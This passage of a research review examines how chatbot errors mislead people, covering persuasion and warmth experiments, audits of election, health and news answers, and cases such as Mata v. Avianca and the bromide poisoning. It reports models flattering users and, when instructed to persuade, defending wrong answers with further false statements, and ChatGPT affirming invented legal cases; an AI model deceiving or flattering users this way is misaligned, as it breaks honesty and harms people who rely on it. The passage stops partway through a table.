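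The largest study of AI persuasion suggests that a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on how much information it gives. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk to 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims that the models made.

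Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, while models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. The other strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values, were less persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant never added more than one point. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

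However, the training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also systematically made their claims less accurate. Asking for more facts was enough to produce this effect, even without asking for false claims. This fits the previous section's account of hallucination, in which a model asked for many specific claims will make some that it has no basis for.

People have little chance of catching false claims when a model makes many claims quickly. When told to use facts, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims in a typical conversation. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which would leave about 20 seconds to check each claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also suggests that AI persuades partly by saying a lot. The AI was more persuasive than expert humans until the researchers limited how much it could say, which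 brought it down to their level.

These studies do not show that false claims are more persuasive than true ones. The instruction to use facts changed both the number of claims and their accuracy, so the persuasion may have come from the number of claims alone. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured political opinions, and someone can move 10 points towards a policy without believing any particular false statement about it. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

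### Friendly chatbots

Most commercial chatbots are friendly, and several experiments have tested whether this makes their errors more believable. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false health information from what they believed was a new AI health assistant, in either a highly conversational style or a plainer one. One of the claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

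People found the claims more credible in the conversational version. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the chatty style, which seems to stop people from using a mental shortcut, the assumption that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements. People who make this assumption are wary of a machine's advice.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, varied a chatbot's warmth while keeping the content the same. Their 199 participants answered six difficult factual questions, and the chatbot suggested the correct answer to three and a wrong answer to the other three. The warm version began "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. It roughly doubled the odds that a participant would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise a 50% chance of agreeing to about 67%.

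The statistical evidence for this result is not very strong, and the effect of warmth on agreement was not significant when the researchers combined the chatbot's right and wrong answers. Participants who used the warm chatbot also did not score significantly worse on the questions it got wrong. One reason may be that each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's answer could still choose another wrong one.

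Flattery was also linked to persuasion in Jones and colleagues' transcripts. When the model flattered a user in its first message, the odds that it later persuaded them were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how much the user disagreed at the start. But the experiments did not assign flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people who already seemed persuadable. Flattery is also not necessary for persuasion, since GPT-5, which the team used in the fourth experiment, flattered people far less often than the older GPT-4.5 and was still very persuasive.

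In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, however, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Politeness is different from warmth or chattiness, so the results need not conflict, but we can't safely conclude that every pleasant manner is misleading.

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared the language model with human advisors, played by other participants. Overall, people agreed with the model in the end 83% of the time and with the human advisors 65% of the time. A perfect record increased agreement with the model but made no significant difference for the human advisors. Nobody told participants which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with the model guessed that it was an AI. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors',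 so the difference in agreement may be due as much to the amount of argument as to any greater trust in AI.

### Warnings

The simplest remedy is a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) tested a warning on 419 people who read genuine text and text with minor or major hallucinations. People who saw the warning rated both kinds of hallucination as less accurate, while their ratings of genuine text did not change significantly. They also clicked "dislike" more often, but their likes and shares hardly changed.

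Such selectivity matters because most of a good model's answers are right. Suppose 95 answers in 100 are correct and users accept 90% of answers, whether right or wrong. If a warning lowers both acceptance rates to 70%, it prevents one false belief (from 4.5 to 3.5) but leads users to reject 19 more correct answers. A warning is therefore much more useful if it makes people read carefully than if it makes them distrust every answer.

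Other results on warnings are less encouraging. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a small icon warning that the information might be wrong did not reduce trust by itself. Jones and colleagues told every participant that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, and most still switched to false answers in the first two experiments. There was no group without this warning, so it may have helped a little. No experiment here tested whether a warning still works after people have seen it hundreds of times, as they do with the notices on commercial chatbots.

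### Checking answers

Liao and Sundar also tested two versions of a button that let users check whether evidence supported the answer. One group had to click it to continue, and another could skip it. Nearly half of the group that could skip it clicked anyway. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and they were less likely to accept the false claims.

People who choose to check may already be more sceptical, so the voluntary button's results probably overstate the effect of checking. The compulsory button is a better test because it reduces this self-selection. However, all the health information in the experiment was false, so the results cannot show whether the buttons would also have made people more confident in correct answers, as a good checking tool should.

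Yazan and colleagues recorded whether people check a chatbot's answers when checking takes more effort. Participants installed a browser extension that logged the pages they opened, and a button beside the chatbot led to a web search. Of the 199 participants, 82 looked at ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. Participants were not detectably more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong.

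Opening more websites did not predict more correct answers. Consulting another AI tool did, but mainly when the first chatbot had been right. This is partly because the researchers picked questions on which websites give conflicting or partly correct information, and used the most common misleading answer as the chatbot's error. A participant who searched for the country with the largest forested area per person could easily find a page with the same wrong answer as the chatbot. An invented birthday would be easier to catch, since no website would give the same date.

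Links to sources make checking quicker, but only if people follow them. The chatbot was instructed to provide links in every answer, yet these made up only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened. Links can also reassure people who never click on them. Sohn, Hong and Park note in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* that citations raised trust in earlier studies, sometimes too much. For the majority who don't follow links, a wrong answer with an impressive list of them may be worse than a wrong answer with none.

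### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot could also say how confident it is in each answer. Unlike a general warning, this tells users which answers to check. According to a short review in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), past experiments found that stated uncertainty helps people spot unreliable advice, encourages them to think harder and reduces overreliance. Most of these experiments expressed it as percentages or in phrases such as "I'm not sure but...".

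In one of these experiments, by Kim and others in 2024, participants answered medical questions and could also search the web. Yazan and colleagues report that searching reduced blind agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but people with the AI still did worse overall than people without it. Stated uncertainty may therefore limit the damage from a poor system without making the system worth using.

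Hedging also helps only if the model is unsure when it is wrong. Most of the wrong answers examined for *Humanity's First Exam* expressed no uncertainty, so even a careful user would have seen no sign that they were wrong. Hedging some answers can also mislead users, because they may take an unhedged answer as a promise that it is right.

### What the experiments leave unknown

Researchers plant errors because they need to know which answers are false, but planted errors differ from ordinary hallucinations. The models in Jones and colleagues' experiments were instructed to persuade, and they defended wrong answers with further false statements in 94% of the relevant conversations. A commercial chatbot may withdraw an unintended error when the user objects, so the experiments may overstate how persuasive ordinary errors are. They are more informative about disinformation, in which someone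 deliberately sets up a chatbot to mislead people. Participants could hardly distinguish unintended errors from deliberate deception. Those with the always-wrong assistant gave almost the same rating to the possibility that it had made errors as to the possibility that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

The experiments also included errors far more often than leading chatbots now make them on everyday questions, so they could not test the conjecture for a model that is right 99% of the time. Such a model has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of answering five questions in a row correctly, so in a five-question session it would usually look the same as a perfect one. A participant would need to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing an error. By then she might have stopped checking altogether, as Weidinger and colleagues feared, or learned which subjects to be careful about. To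 find out which, researchers would have to follow people for months while they used a chatbot for their own purposes.

Another limitation is the length of the conversations, which averaged 1.2 minutes in Jones and colleagues' first experiment. The researchers also told everyone the correct answers at the end, so they could not see whether the false beliefs would have faded on their own. Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up suggests that some effects would last, but it concerned opinions on political issues.

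The participants were mostly psychology students taking part for course credit, or people who answer surveys for money. Yazan and colleagues paid an extra 10 pence for each question. A person with chest pain has much more reason to check an answer, but may be too frightened or hurried to do it. These experiments do not show which effect is larger. Participants with a browser extension recording their searches may also have checked more than they would at home.

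Finally, most of the experiments measured stated beliefs, but harm usually depends on what people do. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a study from the University of California, San Diego, that comes closer to measuring behaviour. People were more likely to buy a product after reading an AI summary of its reviews than after reading a human one, and the AI hallucinated 60% of the time when asked about the products. But the shoppers may have responded to a more positive tone in the summaries, so a purchase does not prove that anyone believed a false claim.

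## Audits of chatbots in public use

Researchers planted most of the false answers in these experiments, so the results cannot show how often people get false answers from the products they use. Audits provide better evidence of this. In an audit, researchers put questions to publicly available chatbots, compare the answers with a reference and report the share that fail. Unlike in most benchmarks, they usually test the product with web search switched on and use questions the public might ask.

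De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six models in June 2026 for *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, an election audit for the non-profit Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD). For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions about voting and five leading questions that contained false or misleading claims. They put each question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. For the ordinary questions, they first compiled complete correct answers from official sources. They then used a language model to look for possible errors in each answer, and seven analysts decided the grades.

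Of the 900 answers to ordinary questions in English, 71% were accurate and complete. About 6% were inaccurate, another 6% were outdated and 16% were incomplete. The error rate could therefore be 6%, 12% or 29%, depending on whether outdated and incomplete answers count as errors. Counting incomplete answers is defensible, because the analysts marked an answer as incomplete only if a voter who followed it could run into trouble, such as missing a deadline or having a ballot rejected.

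Some errors were simple, such as Meta's Muse Spark twice giving election day as 4 November instead of 3 November. Many others came from changes in the law. All six models said, in at least one of the two languages, that Pennsylvania could reject a postal ballot merely because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled against this in 2025. Web search evidently does not always correct a model's outdated knowledge.

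The results also varied by model, state and language. The share of flawed English answers ranged from 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 39% for Muse Spark. The share of answers that were wrong or outdated ranged from 7% for Georgia to 28% for Ohio, and was higher in Spanish (18%) than in English (12%). ISD chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or past controversies, so its figures probably overstate the national error rate.

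### Questions built from known falsehoods

Auditors who are looking for misinformation often start with claims that they already know to be false. This can greatly change the result:

error rate = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Here *w* is the share of users' questions that are about known falsehoods, *a* is the error rate on those questions and *b* is the error rate on all others. Suppose a chatbot gets 30% of questions about known falsehoods wrong, but only 3% of other questions. An audit that asks only about known falsehoods will report an error rate of 30%. If 2% of users' questions are about known falsehoods, the error rate for users is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 3%, or about 3.5%. Both figures are correct, but the audit's is more than eight times as high.

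NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, regularly tests chatbots on known falsehoods. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026), the ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of NewsGuard's tests in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Because the tests are based on known falsehoods, the 35% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots get ordinary news questions wrong. The increase is more informative if the claims were about equally difficult in both years.

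Asking about a known falsehood does not always raise a chatbot's error rate. In ISD's audit, the models affirmed the false or misleading claim in only four of 300 answers (about 1%) to leading questions in English, and refuted it in 91%. They did much worse on ordinary questions. De la Fuente and colleagues think the models did better on the leading questions because journalists and fact-checkers have written so much about past claims of election fraud. The models had more trouble with vaguer claims, and five of the six models failed to refute one about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

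The 1% figure is uncertain because a language model graded the answers to leading questions. Analysts checked a 5% sample and estimated that the grading was 92% to 100% accurate. An 8% error rate would mean 24 wrong grades among the 300 English answers, six times the number of affirmations the grading model found. Errors at that rate could change the 1% figure considerably, but they would not overturn the finding that the tested models refuted most of the claims.

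A published correction does not always solve the problem, however. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online, including AI-generated images and stories about wars. Multiple models gave misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims. A single fact-check may influence a model's answer less than years of coverage of a famous rumour. Full Fact chose its examples because they were false, so its test is evidence that corrections can fail, but it does not measure how often chatbots mislead people about the news.

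The wording of a question can affect the answer even when the question contains no falsehood. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number, but officials can still count a ballot without it by checking the signature. When ISD asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number and only four of those explained the alternative. Direct questions alone would have missed most of these omissions, and voters who have never heard of the rule cannot ask about it directly.

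### A health audit designed to strain the models

*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a fifth of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek were "highly problematic". The chatbots and the figure match those in an audit by Tiller and colleagues, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026. Tiller's team asked each chatbot 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts in each subject graded the answers, rating 30% of the 250 somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

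BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic* defines an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson to ineffective treatment or to harm when followed without professional guidance. This definition is closer to harm than a count of errors, but the experts judged what could happen to a reader, and no patient took part.

The researchers chose subjects in which misinformation is common, and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how often problematic answers occur. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. A chatbot asked to list several treatments has more chances to include a bad one than a chatbot choosing between set answers.

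The answers date from February 2025, 14 months before publication. The study's abstract names the products but not the model versions, and all the models in ISD's 2026 audit are newer. The result is therefore good evidence of a serious weakness in early 2025, but weak evidence of how today's chatbots would perform.

BMJ Group's press release also seems to contain an error about Grok. It gives Grok 29 highly problematic answers out of 50 (58%), which would leave only 20 for the other four chatbots combined. According to the abstract, quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots, and the test statistic for Grok implies about 15 highly problematic answers, about half the press release's figure. The 29 probably includes answers rated somewhat problematic.

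### Which product the auditors test

Companies often object that auditors tested the wrong thing. Fortune (2024) described a workshop whose participants put election questions to five models through custom-built software and rated more than half of the answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. When they asked where to vote in a Philadelphia postcode, for example, Google's Gemini replied that no US voting precinct had that code. Meta told Quartz that the testers had "analyzed the wrong Meta product", saying that Llama 2 was a model for developers and not what the public would use for election questions.

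The objection is reasonable, since a company may add search, filters and election notices to its public chatbot that are absent from the underlying model. It still applies to some recent audits. ISD tested five of its six models through developers' interfaces and collected only Meta's answers from the public chatbot. It made the test more realistic by turning on web search and setting each query's location to the right state, but it acknowledges that the public products may include safeguards that the developer versions lack. Real conversations could also go worse than the test, because a chatbot may eventually agree with a user who keeps pressing a false claim.

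Most audits also ask each question only once, although chatbots can answer the same question differently each time. *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice* put 60 questions about diabetic nerve pain to five chatbots and kept only the first complete answer to each. With enough questions, this can still give a fair average, but it does not show whether a particular error would appear every time or only occasionally, so a small gap between two chatbots may be due to chance.

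A product can change during an audit. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google's search results in two rounds. The share of answers with a factual error fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. But early in February 2026, during the second round, Google began to replace many of its written election answers with lists of links. Google's improvement may therefore partly reflect responses that made no claims to check. ChatGPT kept giving written answers, so its result is better evidence of greater accuracy. The second round also used different questions and covered only three of the original six states, so ChatGPT's improvement is still hard to measure exactly.

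### What counts as an error

The results of news audits depend heavily on how answers are graded. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest of these audits. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They used 30 core questions, according to Radiodays Europe, and graded more than 3,000 answers in June and July 2025.

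EBU (2025) reported in a press release that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. Serious problems with sources, such as missing or incorrect attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. The 45% figure therefore does not mean that almost half the answers were false, since more than half of the faulty answers had no major accuracy problem. Bad sourcing still matters because it makes an answer harder to check, and an invented attribution can damage a broadcaster's reputation.

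Gemini accounted for much of the total. The Sofia Globe's *Study* reports that 76% of its answers had significant issues, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%. BBC/EBU report some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but caution that results from many publishers are not directly comparable with that study's results from one.

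The journalists who graded the answers know the news well, but they work for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience. Some of the faults BBC/EBU list in a companion toolkit, such as an overconfident or inappropriate tone, also take more judgement to identify than a wrong date. Outsiders could therefore probably reproduce the accuracy figure more easily than the overall figure.

Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. About 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so more than half failed for another reason.

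States United's second round is the most extreme case. It found no factual errors, but 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor left out at least one known candidate. Most of the omissions were in lists for Arizona, where at least nine people had declared. A voter could read a list with no errors and not learn that her preferred candidate was running.

| Audit | Broader count | Narrower count |
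|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, ordinary questions in English | 29% inaccurate, outdated or incomplete | 12% inaccurate or outdated |
| EBU and BBC, news | 45% with a significant issue | 20% with a major accuracy problem |
| Forum AI, elections | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | 36% with a factual error |
| Tiller and colleagues, health | 50% problematic | 20% highly problematic |
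| States United, second round | 88.9% of ChatGPT's lists for governor incomplete | 0% with a factual error |

The auditors used different questions, graders and definitions, so the rows cannot be used to rank subjects or products. For example, the narrower count for health measures how serious the problem was, not whether the answer contained a factual error.

### The 48% "error rate" for voter guides

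The Washington Post tested six chatbots by requesting voter guides for addresses in every US county and checking whether each guide gave the right congressional district (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). Just before the 2026 midterms, *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described this review of 3,000 guides under the line "A nearly 48-percent error rate".

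The 48% is the share of guides that named no district at all. Of the other 52%, 22% named the wrong one. The share of all guides with a wrong district was therefore:

0.52 × 0.22 ≈ 0.11

About 11% of the guides named the wrong district, 41% named the right one and 48% named none. Leaving out the district is a fault, because every voter has a House race on the ballot. But a voter given no district knows she has to look elsewhere, while a voter given the wrong one may study candidates she cannot vote for.

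The ranking of chatbots also depends on how the score treats abstentions, as it does with benchmarks. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong district least often, but only because they usually named no district. Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ named the wrong district for more than one address in five.

ChatGPT's guide also listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude's named two candidates for state office in Wyoming as candidates for the US Senate. The reporters traced some of the errors to other websites, many of which appeared to be AI-generated. For example, ChatGPT repeated a mistake about a Georgia county from a small site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him, corrected the page.

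Amazon said it had found the cause of Alexa's errors, and it stopped the assistant from making voter guides. OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to partnerships with Democracy Works, a non-profit that supplies voting information, but these had not prevented the errors. Google said that AI Mode checks its claims against trusted data, and Microsoft said it was looking into the results. OpenAI's chatbot appeared to answer such requests differently after the newspaper contacted the company. An audit can lead to improvements in a product that make the audit's figures out of date.

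### How many people the errors reach

These audits show that chatbots in public use give false answers despite their safeguards. To estimate how many people these answers mislead, researchers would also need to know how many people ask such questions, which ones they ask and what they do with the answers.

It is uncertain how many people use chatbots for election information. Wilkins cites an October 2026 Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US voters said they had done so. Schaul and Duncan cite another survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI for this purpose. The difference may be partly because "AI" can include the summaries above search results. At these rates, between 80,000 and 400,000 of every million voters would use the tools for election information. If each asked one question and 12% of the answers were wrong or outdated, as in ISD's English sample, between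 9,600 and 48,000 people would receive a bad answer.

Those totals still depend on voters asking the same mix of questions as ISD. ISD consulted current and former election officials to make the questions realistic, but gave each one equal weight. Far more people may ask when the election is than how to correct a mismatched signature. If the common questions are easier, the average voter will see errors less often than ISD did.

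*The risks of AI-generated health advice (2026)*, a journal editorial, cites OpenAI's figure that more than 230 million people a week use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice. This includes people who ask ordinary questions, such as how much water to drink. Multiplying the figure by the 20% rate of highly problematic answers would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how many people receive such answers, because that rate comes from questions that researchers designed to produce bad advice, and from five chatbots as they were in early 2025.

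An audit also does not include a reader who might notice the mistake. Most of the voter guides in the Washington Post's test carried a warning or referred voters to an official website, although often below a long and partly incorrect answer. A voter who was wrongly told that the election was on 4 November might have believed it, checked it or seen the right date on a poster. Researchers would need the companies' conversation records or the voter's own account to find out whether anyone missed the vote because of that answer.

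## Case reports, court rulings and incident records

An audit would not record a voter who missed the election because a chatbot gave her the wrong date, but a court ruling, medical report or news story might. For each case, one can ask what the system said, who relied on it, what happened as a result and who was held responsible.

### Invented legal citations

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case because he had sued too late. His lawyers replied with a brief that cited several court decisions that supported his position. ChatGPT had made up these decisions when one of the lawyers used it for legal research.

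Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions that Mata's lawyers had cited, and the judge ordered Mata's side to produce them. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it said yes. Mata's side then filed ChatGPT-generated text as if it came from the decisions. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'" (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). He objected less to the lawyers' use of ChatGPT than to their standing by the decisions after others had questioned them.

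*Mata v. Avianca* includes every step from a false output to a loss. The lawyer read the output, believed it and acted on it, and part of the loss fell on Avianca's lawyers and the court, who spent time looking for cases that did not exist. But Mata probably did not lose his claim because of the invented decisions. The judge dismissed it as filed too late under the treaty that governs international flights, and real precedents might not have saved it.

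Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of similar rulings from around the world. Several people have noted its size on different dates:

| Date of count | Cases listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

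The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the third from TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and the last from the legal technology vendor Vaquill. Vaquill also reports that 1,492 of the 2,184 cases were in the United States. The database grew much faster in the first half of 2026 than in the second half of 2025, but growth then levelled off at about five cases a day.

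Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which Charlotin describes as a judgement call. The list therefore omits fake citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision.

More cases could mean more errors or better detection. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the increase, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is weak because a fake citation that neither the judge nor the opponent noticed in 2023 left no ruling to find today. Greater use of AI is another likely cause, and it can increase the number of cases even while each answer becomes more reliable. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students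 on summer placements said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, who often cannot get a lawyer. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that both these litigants and the lawyers had mostly used chatbots. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and others, which found that specialised legal research tools also hallucinated, at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they were built to search legal documents before answering.

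Counts of British cases depend heavily on what they include. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October. A month later, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported at least 25 for the year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Lee includes suspected cases from the whole UK. The Bureau searched only published judgments from England and Wales, but it also counted undisclosed AI use and other problems with AI tools.

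As a result, the Bureau's cases involve different kinds of problem. In a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. In a case of grievous bodily harm, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a mother and asked it to write a victim's statement tear-jerking enough to secure the highest sentence. The judges condemned the practice but refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, and the officer lost their frontline role. The barrister's case involves a hallucination, but the main problem in the police case was the officer's instruction, which Copilot may have followed exactly.

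People can also rely on a language model without setting out to use one. According to a report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a senior Crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, and the Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

In these cases the courts blamed the person who filed or prepared the document, with good reason, because lawyers must check what they tell a court and a citation takes only minutes to look up. But the company that supplied the chatbot is not a party to such a case, so the judge does not have to decide whether it was also at fault. Two thousand rulings against users are therefore poor evidence that developers bear no responsibility.

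### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He became increasingly paranoid, had hallucinations and tried to escape, and the hospital held him for psychiatric treatment.

Once his condition improved, the patient explained that he had read about the dangers of table salt (sodium chloride) and had tried to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

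The doctors measured the bromide in the man's blood but never saw his chat records, so they do not know his exact question or ChatGPT's exact answer. They inferred from the dates that he had probably used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The doctors thought a professional would have asked.

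This affects how to classify the case. If the man asked what he could eat instead of salt and ChatGPT recommended bromide, the answer was dangerously false. If he asked what could replace chloride in general, "bromide" may have been a true answer, since it can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning. The harm would then have come from a true statement that lacked a warning. He may also have received a warning and ignored it, and his blood test result would have been the same in all three cases.

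The patient had other influences too. He had studied nutrition at college, was already determined to give up chloride, and might have found the same suggestion on a website. The report is good evidence that a chatbot's answer can contribute to a serious poisoning, but weaker evidence that the answer was false or that he would have stayed well without it. No court considered who was responsible.

### The airline that had to honour its chatbot's answer

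The loss in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* was small, but the chatbot's words survived because the customer kept a screenshot. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The same answer linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied for a refund and did not get it.

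British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ruled in his favour in February 2024. It applied the law of negligent misrepresentation, which has five requirements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. The customer reasonably relied on it.
5. He suffered a loss as a result.

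These requirements closely match the steps from false output to harm. The fourth was the most contested, because Moffatt could have clicked the link. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of a company's website less than another. It also rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fare he paid and the one he had expected.

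The case may not be an example of AI hallucination, though it is often cited as one. Moffatt used the chatbot shortly before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The false answer could have come from an outdated script. The ruling did not depend on the type of software, because the tribunal was deciding whether the airline had taken reasonable care to make sure its information was accurate. A company that used a language model instead of a script would have the same duty but probably less control over the wording.

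### Defamation, and why courts ask whether anyone believed it

A false statement is generally defamatory if it damages someone's reputation. Mark Walters, an American radio host, brought one of the first defamation claims against an AI company. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group. ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full complaint, it first replied that it could not open links, but then produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real complaint did not mention Walters.

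Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for three reasons:

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it could make mistakes and that it could not open the link, and Riehl himself did not believe the accusation.
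- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, or that it met the stricter test for public figures, which requires that a publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.
- **Damage.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual loss, and he could not recover other kinds of damages either.

The court asked whether Riehl believed the summary because an accusation damages a person's reputation only if someone believes it. The belief requirement also protects novelists and satirists, who write false sentences about real people without expecting readers to take them literally. The duty to avoid careless speech proposed by Wachter and colleagues would apply even if Riehl did not believe the summary, as long as an average user would reasonably have believed it.

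The ruling protects companies less than it may seem to. Riehl had the real complaint, knew the organisation and had seen ChatGPT fail to open the link minutes earlier. An employer checking a job applicant's name would have none of these advantages. If courts treated every output as unbelievable because of a standard disclaimer, companies could avoid liability with a notice that has little effect on readers, like the warning icon in Liao and Sundar's experiment.

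In later disputes, readers allegedly believed the output. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in 2025 after AI summaries in search results falsely said that the state's attorney general was suing it. The company says customers cancelled contracts as a result. In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because a Google summary had wrongly described him as a sex offender. The community later apologised to him. Unlike Walters, MacIsaac can point to a reader who believed the accusation and acted on it. Search summaries also appear above the results without the user opening a chatbot, which may make it harder to argue that readers knew to be sceptical.

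The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and took him on as an adviser on political bias in AI. In October he sued Google over other false accusations. Neither his suit against Google nor Wolf River's had reached a verdict by the end of 2025. A settlement can compensate the person but leaves no ruling on whether a company is responsible for what its model generates about people.

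### Collections of incidents

Researchers compare false information with other problems by coding hundreds or thousands of records with the same categories. The table shows the share of material in each of four studies that concerns false information.

| Study | Material | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 incidents involving companies that file with US securities regulators | False or misleading information | About 9% |
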